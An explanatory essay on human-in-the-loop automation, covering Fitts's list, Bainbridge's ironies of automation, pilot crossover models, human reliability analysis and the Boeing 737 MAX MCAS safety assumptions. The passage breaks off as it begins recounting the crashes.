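# The person as a variable in automated systems: human-in-the-loop control and the limits of meaningful human control

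## What it means to have a person in the loop

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system that leaves part of the work to a person. The person may steer it, approve what it proposes, or watch it and step in when something goes wrong. People hold such positions in airliners, chemical plants, missile defences and the training of AI models. Legislators and technology companies often point to these people as proof that somebody remains accountable. Since the 1940s, psychologists in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have investigated whether a person can do what such a position demands.

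The loop in the phrase is a feedback loop, a term from control engineering for repeatedly measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference. A driver who wants to travel at 100 kilometres an hour looks at the speedometer, sees 94, presses the accelerator and looks again a moment later. If the driver stops looking, there is no longer a loop. With cruise control, a sensor, a small computer and the throttle carry out the same steps, and the driver can watch with a foot near the brake.

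A person *in* the loop approves or carries out each action. A person *on* the loop watches and can intervene. A person *out of* the loop cannot intervene, like a passenger in a driverless taxi without pedals.

Which of these categories applies depends on how the process is defined. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case against the phrase, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and the decision to switch the device on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. Driving also contains several nested loops, as *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) explains. Drivers correct the steering and pedals from one moment to the next, plan manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or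 minutes, and choose a route over minutes or hours. Automation can take over the innermost loop and leave the others to the driver, so whether a person is in the loop depends on which loop is meant.

### Three uses of the phrase

The oldest use of "in the loop" comes from aviation and the control of plants such as refineries and power stations. A 1965 review for NASA, which DiNapoli cites, divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems "containing a human in the loop". A 1972 patent for automated aircraft control used "left out of the loop" to describe the controller's place in the system while a computer directed the planes. In the 1970s and 1980s, experimenters found that pilots whom automation had removed from manual control were slower to notice a change in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well. "Out of the loop" then came to describe a person who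 has lost track of what the machine is doing. Some researchers use it for a driver whose hands are off the wheel, and others for a driver who is not paying attention to the road. Merat and colleagues, who found that specialists in their own working group disagreed about what the loop was, tie their definitions to both physical control and monitoring.

In debates about weapons, the phrase concerns permission to fire. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) gives the usual definitions: an in-the-loop weapon fires only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The second category can be hard to separate from the third when the operator has little time to intervene. Human Rights Watch cites the military writer Peter W. Singer, who says that the operator of an American gun that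 shoots down rockets and mortar shells has half a second to override it. The organisation therefore also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor can do very little.

Some people who work on military policy want to drop the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the US directive on such weapons, which his Pentagon office rewrote in 2023, never uses it. The directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before launch. He thinks talk of a loop wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles lack. DiNapoli has nearly the opposite complaint, that the phrase requires too little because it sets no threshold for the quality of the person's involvement. He prefers "meaningful human control", roughly the requirement that people have enough understanding,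 time and power over a system to be responsible for what it does.

For machine-learning engineers, the human in the loop is usually someone who labels the examples a model learns from, corrects its output or picks the better of two answers. A training program compares the model's output with those judgments and adjusts the model. The person supplies the measurement but does not control the system. Unlike a pilot, who controls the aircraft as it flies, this person may have finished work months before the first customer uses the model. A company can therefore truthfully say "there is a human in the loop" even if nobody could stop the system today.

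### The human variable

An engineer who puts a person in a loop needs a way to describe that person. For example, the engineer needs to know how long drivers take to react to tell whether a driver can take over from a failing cruise control. The *human variable* is the quantity that represents a person in a design, such as a delay, an error probability, an attention level or a preference.

Designers have a good reason to want a description of the person in the loop. Whether a loop settles down or swings ever more wildly depends on how strongly and how late each part responds to its input. The person is one of those parts, and without a description of every part, nobody can calculate how the loop will behave and a regulator cannot certify the whole system. On this view, it would be careless to leave the person out of the analysis.

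*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, March 1951) is the founding document of this way of thinking. It set out a research programme for the American agency that was developing air-traffic equipment. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, led the group of ten. They wanted to know what performance to expect from people at each task, how much individuals differed, and how to measure people in terms that allowed comparison with machines. They called the operator, the person who works or watches the system, a "link" in a control or communication system. Fitts had already described "man as a link in a control system" in a chapter that became the basis of a US Air Force report.

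A pilot's reaction time is one example of a human variable. Experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, compared with 1.35 seconds when they looked at the ground instead. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers 155 metres in 1.55 seconds, and a designer who ignores that delay will build something that does not work. Aeronautical engineers later went further and described the pilot with equations.

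The choice of what to measure also reflects a judgment about people. In their chapter on testing systems, Fitts and colleagues wrote that "in many contexts variability and error are synonymous", and they listed the absence of variability as one measure of efficiency. Thomas Gordon, who reviewed the draft, warned in a comment included in the foreword that what a person does is not always a simple function of what reaches the senses, and that the new field must guard against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

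### Fitts's list

The 1951 study is famous mostly for one page, on which the group compared people with the machines of the day.

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
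| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the list is a rule for assigning each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. It has been in use for a very long time. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times about AI on the battlefield and in the office, still refers to it.

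Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than the rule suggests. They said that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and the claim that only people reason inductively is now plainly out of date. They also advised against relying on a system that runs automatically while a person monitors it and takes over in an emergency. People grow bored during long stretches of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep, and someone who takes over needs to have followed the traffic for a while beforehand. They concluded that operators should have active work to do and that machines should monitor people, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They noted that railways had long ago given the job of moving trains to people and the job of preventing collisions mainly to automatic equipment.

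Successfully modelling a person as a variable in a system is an argument for removing that person. This is a problem for the Fitts list, and Fitts himself described it in 1962. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes his argument that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they will have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should then be able to build a device that performs it as well or better. A year later, the critic Nehemiah Jordan concluded that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the person becomes comparable to a machine.

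de Winter and Dodou think this objection misfires, because the left-hand column named abilities that nobody at the time could describe mechanically. That answers Jordan for 1951. It is a weaker answer each time an item leaves the column. They are on firmer ground when they defend the list as a description of what engineers do: automation does tend to take the routine tasks and leave people the planning and diagnosis. As a guide to what engineers *should* do, it has nothing about fatigue, practice, or how one task prepares a person for another. Fitts, by 1962, was calling his own effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

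### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to the person left with the tasks that have not been automated. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge argues that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate them from the system. This view persists in a US Air Force forecast, quoted by Human Rights Watch, that by 2030 humans would be "the weakest component" in a wide array of systems. But designers also make mistakes, and these can become a major source of trouble in the running plant. Bainbridge had no figures for this. She wrote that people who had collected data were reluctant to publish it because it is hard to interpret and people disagree about where an error began.

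A designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves a person to do every task that the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or belong together, and often nobody thought much about how to support the person who does them. In practice, that person watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they ought to be more skilled than average.

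Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for this. An operator called by an alarm to an emergency already under way has had no time to do so. Bainbridge also feared that some automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

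Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An operator therefore cannot be relied on simply to watch and call for help. An alarm can replace the watching, but someone must still notice if the alarm fails. Plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

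Bainbridge's most serious point is that checking the computer's decisions is what she called an impossible task, even for a fully attentive operator. The owner installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, using more information and in less time. Nobody can follow its reasoning at that speed, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgment the owner had found inadequate.

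Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag. It is related to lapses of attention but distinct from them, because an operator can be alert and looking at the right dial and still follow the machine.

Bainbridge still wanted engineers to automate the response to failures that unfold within seconds. If they could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she proposed that operators take manual control for part of every shift or practice on simulators. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may therefore require the most spending on training. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the 1951 study had already made many of these points three decades earlier, including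 that pilots lose manual skill by relying on the autopilot.

### Variability as the reason things work

Bainbridge criticized how designers respond to the unreliable operator. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, disputes the description of the operator as unreliable. In the lecture slides *Human factors in control* (Hollnagel, 2023), he traces the conventional view back to Fitts. On that view, humans are too imprecise, variable and slow, so engineers must train them, design around them or automate their work. Hollnagel objects that real work never quite matches the written procedure. Time, staff or information runs short, and people adjust what they do to fit. Those same shortages make the adjustments approximate. The adjustments are why everyday work is mostly safe and effective, but also why it sometimes goes wrong.

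His example is a German approach controller talking to an arriving airliner. The standard message, with every prescribed word, takes 4.7 seconds. The controller's actual message opens with a local greeting, drops "identified", "cleared" and "approved", and takes 3.0 seconds. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour need about 700. If every message were as long as this one, the standard wording would fill nearly 55 minutes of each hour and the short wording 35, not counting the pilots' readbacks. An auditor applying the rules would record 700 deviations an hour, but without them the traffic might not fit on the frequency.

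Hollnagel makes a strong case against treating variability and error as synonyms, but his account is much less help to someone who has to certify a system. The shortened message saves time until a pilot mishears it, and the account gives no way to tell beforehand which adjustment will be the bad one. De Winter and Dodou similarly complain that the theories of his whole school of thought are hard to test and offer no guidance on whether to automate a given function. Hollnagel also draws too sharp a contrast with Fitts. The 1951 study that equated variability with error also named flexibility as one of the greatest advantages of having people in a system. It measured variability in seconds of delay or numbers of mistakes, but had no unit for flexibility. Engineers who base a design on what they can measure will tend to count people's mistakes and miss the problems people quietly correct.

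When a human variable doesn't match the actual people, calibration means adjusting one to fit the other. Engineers can change the model to match people, or the company or agency that runs the system can change people's trust or behaviour to match the machine. The word "calibration" alone doesn't show which was changed, so it always needs an object.

In 1951 Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the Fitts study, wrote that psychologists had spent most of the century selecting and training workers to suit existing equipment, and that machines should instead "be made for men". Hollnagel, drawing on a 1959 paper by F. V. Taylor and W. D. Garvey, points out that with enough training, operators can perform as well on a bad design as on a good one in normal operation, so a buyer may choose the worse design. The difference can reappear when the operators are under stress.

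## The pilot as a control element

In 1930 W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, writing for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee, thought a mathematical study of piloted flight was almost impossible because a pilot can learn to fly almost any aircraft. They reasoned that a pilot who gets the best out of one machine by working the controls in a certain way will change methods in another, perhaps without noticing, and that the possible methods are too numerous for a general analysis. McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote this verdict near the start of *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a long account of how engineers worked around this difficulty by finding a law for the pilot and aircraft together after giving up on one for the pilot alone.

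### Tustin's gun layers

The work began with guns. Arnold Tustin was an electrical engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers, a British manufacturer of powered gun drives. By 1942, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*, he was lecturing on the company's methods for designing gun controls. Engineers already had a good theory of servomechanisms, powered devices that use feedback to follow a command. It worked best for linear devices, in which twice the error produces twice the correction. Tustin hoped that the hand movements of a gun layer, the man who aimed the gun, would also be roughly linear, so that he could calculate the behaviour of a manually controlled gun as he did for an automatic one.

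Tustin recorded handle movements and aiming errors while gun layers tracked a simulated moving target. A linear law approximated their response closely enough to be useful, although the response itself was not linear. The speed at which a layer moved the handle depended on the size of the error and how fast the error was changing, after a delay that matched what physiologists knew of nerve transmission. *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* (Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna, 2022) describes the wartime approach as treating the human controller as "an inanimate servomechanism". Tustin chose a linear law because he knew how to calculate with it, and then measured how far people departed from it.

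He split the response into two parts to keep track of the departure. The *describing function* is the linear rule that best predicts what the person does with a given kind of input. The *remnant* is the rest of the response. Both hold only for the conditions in which the experimenter measured them. If the target moves differently, or the gun responds differently to the handle, the experimenter needs a new describing function.

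From the beginning, critics suspected that a nonlinear model would explain much of the remnant, and that using a linear one hid what was distinctively human about people's control. McRuer and Krendel answer that, in simple tracking tasks, most of the remnant comes from random moment-to-moment changes in the pilot's delay and strength of response, which no formula could predict. This is a good explanation for most of the remnant, but some of it is deliberate. Pilots occasionally add a small, rapid oscillation to the stick to smooth out irregularities in the control system. This skill counts as noise in the equations, much as variability counted as error in the 1951 air-traffic study.

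### One pilot, two vehicles

After the war, the US Navy and Air Force paid for similar measurements on pilots. By 1974 there were three decades of results, which McRuer and Krendel summarized for NATO's aerospace research advisory group. McRuer was president of Systems Technology, a California company that had done many of the studies they cite, so the two were hardly neutral when they wrote about the method, "it should work and it does". Still, the central finding is easy to check, and other laboratories reproduced it.

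Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory task. A signal that looks random pushes a spot away from a mark on a screen, and the pilot presses a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger to bring the spot back. The screen shows only the error. An analogue computer simulates the vehicle, so the experimenter can switch to a different vehicle without changing the stick or the screen.

McRuer and Krendel had a professional flying instructor control several vehicles in turn. In one of them, the stick set the speed of movement, so holding it over kept the vehicle moving at a steady rate. A car's heading responds to the steering wheel in roughly this way at low to moderate speeds. The instructor's stick movements with this vehicle were a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds.

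With another vehicle, the stick set the acceleration, as in a spacecraft without automatic damping. Such a vehicle keeps drifting after the pilot lets go. A pilot who responded only to the size of the error would still be pushing towards the mark as the vehicle reached it, and would overshoot. The instructor responded instead to how fast the error was changing, with a delay of 0.43 seconds. Engineers call responding to the rate of change *lead*, because the pilot acts on where the error is going.

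The instructor had changed behaviour completely, and yet the combination of instructor and vehicle followed the same law both times. This is the *crossover model*:

Yp(jω)·Yc(jω) ≈ ωc·exp(−jωτ)/(jω)

Yp is the pilot's describing function and Yc is the response of the vehicle. Their product describes how the error on the screen becomes movement of the vehicle. The frequency ω is how rapidly the error swings back and forth, in radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.3 radians). The j is the square root of −1, which lets engineers track the timing of a response as well as its size. Dividing by jω makes corrections accumulate over time, so the slower the error, the larger the correction. The term exp(−jωτ) delays the response by τ, which covers the pilot's perception, thinking, nerves and muscles, plus any lag in the machine.

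The remaining term, ωc, is the crossover frequency, at which the correction is as large as the error. The pilot suppresses slower errors well but can do little about much faster ones. The law holds only near this frequency, but the loop's behavior there determines whether it is stable.

| | Stick sets speed | Stick sets acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, Yc | Kc/(jω) | Kc/(jω)² |
| Pilot, Yp | Kp·exp(−jωτ) | Kp·jω·exp(−jωτ) |
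| Pilot and vehicle together | KpKc·exp(−jωτ)/(jω) | KpKc·exp(−jωτ)/(jω) |
| Typical measured crossover frequency | 4.75 rad/s | 3.25 rad/s |
| Typical measured delay | 0.18 s | 0.33 s |

Kc is the vehicle's sensitivity, Kp is the strength of the pilot's response, and ωc is their product. The last two rows come from a larger set of experiments than the demonstration with the instructor. *Manual Control II*, a set of 2011 lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, says that the model treats human and machine "as a team".

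The form of the law stays the same, but its values depend on both the pilot and the vehicle. An engineer designing a system therefore cannot look up a pilot's delay without specifying what the pilot is flying. The same instructor had a delay of 0.43 seconds with the acceleration control but only 0.07 seconds with a mildly unstable vehicle that demanded constant attention.

### How much delay the loop can bear

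In the crossover model, the vehicle closes on its target at a speed equal to ωc times the error that the pilot saw τ seconds ago. This delay causes trouble because, while the vehicle is moving, the pilot is still correcting an error that has already shrunk.

A correction that arrives half a cycle (180°) late pushes in the wrong direction and keeps the oscillation going. The gradual build-up of corrections contributes 90° of lag, and the delay adds ωc·τ, converted from radians to degrees. The *phase margin* is the additional lag the loop can tolerate before the total reaches 180°, so it equals 90° minus ωc·τ.

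At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds produces a phase lag of 0.9 radians, or about 52°, which leaves a phase margin of 38°. Adding 0.2 seconds to the delay increases the lag to 1.5 radians, or about 86°, and reduces the margin to 4°.

Suppose the aircraft has to roll by 10°. With the shorter delay, the equation predicts that it will overshoot by about 4° and then settle, with each swing about two-fifths the size of the last. With the longer delay, it overshoots by the full 10°, and each later swing is only about 6 percent smaller than the one before. This example only illustrates what the angles mean, since a skilled pilot would handle a single sudden command differently. At about 0.52 seconds of total delay, the margin reaches zero and the swings never die out.

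The pilot cannot remove the delay but can compensate for it by responding more gently, which lowers the crossover frequency. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a crossover frequency of 1.8 radians per second restores the old margin of 38°. But by McRuer and Krendel's rule of thumb, the typical tracking error is inversely proportional to the crossover frequency, so it grows by about two-thirds.

The extra 0.2 seconds can come entirely from the machine, since τ includes its lags. Aviators call the resulting swings "pilot-induced oscillation". McRuer and Krendel list causes that engineers had traced in real aircraft, and most are properties of the machine, such as oversensitive controls, weights and springs in the stick linkage, or an elevator that could not move fast enough. The model's great practical success was helping engineers find faults in the aircraft that they might otherwise have blamed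 on the pilot.

### The price of adapting

McRuer and Krendel describe the pilot as an "active, sophisticated, and knowledgeable system component, not an afterthought", who makes up for whatever the aircraft lacks. They also insist that doing so puts the pilot under stress, demands concentration and reduces the pilot's ability to cope with the unexpected.

As the table above shows, a vehicle that requires lead also lengthens the pilot's delay. The simple formula gives a phase margin of about 41° for the speed control and 29° for the acceleration control. The remnant grows as well. But much of the burden on the pilot does not appear in the tracking record, because the pilot's adaptation keeps the combined behaviour steady. A designer who looks only at how well the aircraft follows its course may not notice how hard the pilot is working. A bad control panel can go unnoticed in the same way,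 because well-trained operators run it well on an ordinary day.

Test pilots grade an aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for an aircraft that will go out of control during some part of the task. The grade descriptions refer repeatedly to how much the pilot has to compensate. According to the MIT slides, pilots dislike having to supply lead, and they give poor ratings to vehicles whose controls set acceleration.

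Another way to measure a pilot's spare capacity is to add a second task and make it harder until performance on the first suffers. In an experiment that McRuer and Krendel describe, pilots flew a main task while steadying a second, unstable system. The apparatus made the second system more unstable as long as the error on the main task stayed small, and less unstable when that error grew. The level at which the instability settled was the measure of spare capacity. A pilot who could manage no second task was using full capacity on the first. The scores agreed closely with the pilots' own ratings of the same vehicles.

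I would not rely too heavily on the close fit. McRuer and Krendel themselves call the data limited and the experiment hard to perform and generalize.

The idea behind it is still sound. A pilot draws on spare capacity when something goes wrong, and an aircraft that uses it up in normal flight leaves little for an emergency.

### What the equation leaves out

The measurements came from well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention, and the experimenters kept heat, noise and other disturbances away. McRuer and Krendel say the measured crossover frequencies are too high and the delays too short for ordinary flying. A designer who uses the table's 0.18-second delay is assuming that the pilot is doing nothing else.

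The laboratory task also captures only the most basic kind of control. McRuer and Krendel compare a pilot who can see only the error to a motorist slowly following a painted line through dense fog. When people can see the road ahead, they anticipate what is coming. With enough practice, they perform whole sequences of movement from memory, as a driver does when overtaking, and check only occasionally that things are going as expected.

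The experimenter gives the pilot in the equation a single goal, to make the error small. A later approach, the *optimal control model*, assumes that the pilot weighs precision against effort. The model can also allow for imperfect attention. But the analyst still sets the weights and can adjust several more parameters until the model fits the data. The MIT slides include a warning in capital letters about using the model for prediction.

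The describing function is less suited to sudden events, because it is an average over at least 5 to 10 seconds and assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout. McRuer and Krendel reasonably consider that assumption safe for the overwhelming majority of "non-emergency conditions", but designers most need to predict the pilot's behavior in emergencies. They report that when only the sensitivity of a simple control changed, pilots began to respond correctly within about half a second and had the error under control in about a second. When the stick went from setting position to setting acceleration, pilots also noticed and reacted within about a second, but oscillations of 6 to 20 seconds often followed while they learned to fly the changed vehicle.

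Nothing in Yp represents a decision to stop, either. Scibilia and colleagues use a classification by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished between skilled continuous control, following stored rules, and working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Traditional control models mainly describe the first. They do not cover a pilot's decision to abandon a landing or switch off a system that is behaving incorrectly.

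### Pilots who must notice a change

Later researchers have tried to extend the mathematics to aircraft whose dynamics change in flight. Patel's (2024) Delft master's thesis, *Pilot's Detection of Change in Aircraft Dynamics*, traces this work back to experiments in the 1960s by L. R. Young and colleagues, who divided the pilot's adaptation into three phases: detecting the change, identifying it, and reducing the resulting error. The crossover model describes only the pilot's behavior after these phases.

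J. D. McDonnell tried to measure how long pilots took to detect a failure. He switched the simulated aircraft abruptly from one behaviour to another, as a failure of its automatic damping might, and had pilots press a button on the stick when they recognized the change. In 1969 A. V. Phatak and G. A. Bekey proposed that pilots detect a failure when the error, and the speed at which it grows, become unusually large. The idea is plausible, but later researchers at Delft found no thresholds that held from one vehicle to another. Another study in Patel's review suggests that pilots track better after a failure if it changes the aircraft's behaviour less. This finding is more useful to designers because they can apply it without knowing exactly how long detection takes.

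Patel complains that the field has put most of its effort into elaborate equations for changing behaviour and little into understanding how pilots adapt. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (Habboush and Yildiz, 2022) shows both the strength and the limits of the mathematical approach. It deals with aircraft whose flight computer also adapts, changing its own settings when the aircraft is damaged or behaves unexpectedly. In several earlier flight tests, adaptive controllers and human pilots had interacted badly because each was adjusting to a system that the other kept changing.

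Habboush and Yildiz's simulated pilot compares the aircraft's motion with what the crossover model would produce and keeps revising its responses to reduce the difference. Because its reactions are delayed, it has to act on a prediction of where the aircraft will be a moment later. Habboush and Yildiz prove that the errors stay within bounds if the delay is below a certain limit. The proof covers only the equations, so experiments are needed to test whether people revise their responses by the same rules. The simulated pilot is also given knowledge of the undamaged aircraft and the length of its own delay, and it cannot switch the flight computer off.

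## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

A regulator cannot use the crossover model to predict whether a crew will recognise that a system is failing and switch it off. A manufacturer has to answer that question in its *safety case*, the documented argument that a machine is safe enough to use. Engineers can assign the person an error probability, much as they assign a pump a failure rate, or they can assume that the person responds correctly and analyse only what happens afterwards.

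Nuclear analysts developed a detailed method based on the probabilities of human error, while aircraft manufacturers have mostly assumed how pilots will respond. Boeing made such an assumption for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### Error rates for people

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely people are to make mistakes that affect a system's safety. Its best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

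The analyst breaks a job into tasks, lists how each could go wrong and gives every error a basic probability. The general figure for skipping a step or doing it wrongly is 3 in 1,000. The analyst adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, inexperience or badly labelled switches, then draws a tree that splits at each task into success and failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence.

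In one example, a technician sets the trip points of three instruments with test equipment he must first set up. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a wrong setup at 1 in 100. If the setup is wrong, all three instruments appear to need changing. They judged that the technician would change the first without suspicion. When the second also needed changing, he would become suspicious and find his mistake nine times in ten. If he did not, he would change the third as well. The chance of three wrong trip points is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 1 in 1,000. Three independent mistakes, each with a chance of 1 in 100, would occur together once in a million.

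The difference comes from what the handbook calls *dependence*, which means that after one failure, another becomes more likely. Suppose two people check the same work and each misses a fault 1 percent of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.01 percent chance that both miss it, but this is correct only if the second person's chance of missing the fault is the same whether or not the first has missed it. Swain and Guttmann thought complete independence very unusual. They defined five levels of dependence, using N for the second person's basic error probability.

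| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails after the first has failed | Value when N is 1% | Both checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Under high dependence, adding a second checker only halves the number of faults that get through, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would expect a hundredfold reduction.

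The handbook illustrates the levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures from top to bottom and then checks the sum the same way is likely to repeat any mistake, so the dependence is high. Checking from bottom to top lowers the dependence, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 in both directions.

Swain and Guttmann based the formulas on their own sense of what was believable in a nuclear plant, not on measurements of people checking each other. They first tried spacing the levels evenly, at roughly 25, 50 and 75 percent, but rejected this because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. They called the new values interim and told analysts to use real data wherever it existed.

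Critics of THERP object that it treats people like hardware, and its arithmetic does. In one example, Swain and Guttmann add a 1 percent chance that a worker leaves a valve in the wrong position to a 0.1 percent chance that the valve itself fails, and use the sum as the failure rate of that part of the plant. But a person, unlike a valve, acts on beliefs about what is happening. Someone who has misread the situation may carry out every step of the wrong procedure perfectly, and a tree that the analyst drew from the right procedure may have no branch for that.

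Swain and Guttmann wrote that one mistake usually affects the next through the worker's own reaction to it, whereas a burst pipe can directly damage its neighbour. They put sound psychology ahead of mathematics, but for one curve of human performance they chose a convenient formula over others that might have fitted better, as Tustin had done with his gun layers. They recommended their numbers for comparing designs within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. These are reasonable uses for rough numbers, and the method at least requires the analyst to account for human error.

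### What the MAX's software did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Early in the design work, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing countered the upward push partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

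MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabilizer to *trim* the aircraft so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how the original version of MCAS worked. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor on either side of the aircraft showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. A false high reading could therefore activate MCAS repeatedly.

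### The pilot in Boeing's safety assessment

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated without cause and pushed the nose down as far as it could. It rated the hazard "major", the second of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard may make the aircraft harder to control, reduce its backup systems or add to the crew's workload.

The rating determined how much protection the design needed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that an airliner must be able to fly on and land after any single failure. If Boeing had judged a false activation catastrophic, it could not have let one bad sensor cause it. Boeing assumed that a pilot would step in, and relied on that instead of a second sensor.

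Assuming that the pilot will respond correctly sets the probability of pilot error to zero, and the estimated crash rate depends heavily on that value. Aviation safety assessments commonly allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Suppose that false activations happened once in 100,000 hours and that crews failed to stop 1 in 100 of them. The aircraft would then crash once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit. If a second pilot could catch the first one's mistake, but with high dependence between them, the crash rate would still be about 50 times the limit. To stay within the limit, crews could fail to stop no more than 1 in 10,000 false activations.

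Boeing told the NTSB that, for flight controls on all its models, it assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would act immediately to relieve the force on the column and would follow any emergency steps they had memorised. Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, a failure with its own procedure. That procedure includes holding the column firmly, setting two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and trimming by hand.

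Boeing had taken the word "immediate" from FAA guidance on flight testing. Other guidance gave times in seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), summarises what the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found about these times. The FAA told test pilots to wait before correcting a fault they had deliberately introduced, allowing at least one second to recognise it and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds.

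A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no fault. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's times, but it did find studies that contradicted them. In several FAA experiments, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. NASA researchers found that working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance suggested, even when they expected the event. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time was less than one second.

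Boeing had few alternatives to the assumption. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study reported that no methods were available to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The nuclear industry had been estimating such probabilities for more than two decades, but it had not settled on a method, as THERP's interim formulas show.

### The test and the flights

Boeing tested its assumptions about MCAS in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning beside them, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose going down. According to the NTSB, Boeing wanted to know how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a false sensor reading.

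On the real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading had other effects besides moving the stabilizer. The computers also used the angle of attack to correct the airspeed and altitude, so the captain's readings differed from the first officer's, which set off two alerts. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall. This all began around take-off, before MCAS activated. A crew then had to notice the stabilizer moving while they were still working out whether their airspeed reading was correct and whether they were about to stall.

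The movement also differed from a continuous runaway because MCAS ran for about ten seconds and then stopped. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, it started again five seconds later. A crew could reasonably think after each correction that they had dealt with the problem.

Three crews met this failure, two of them in the same Lion Air aircraft on successive flights.

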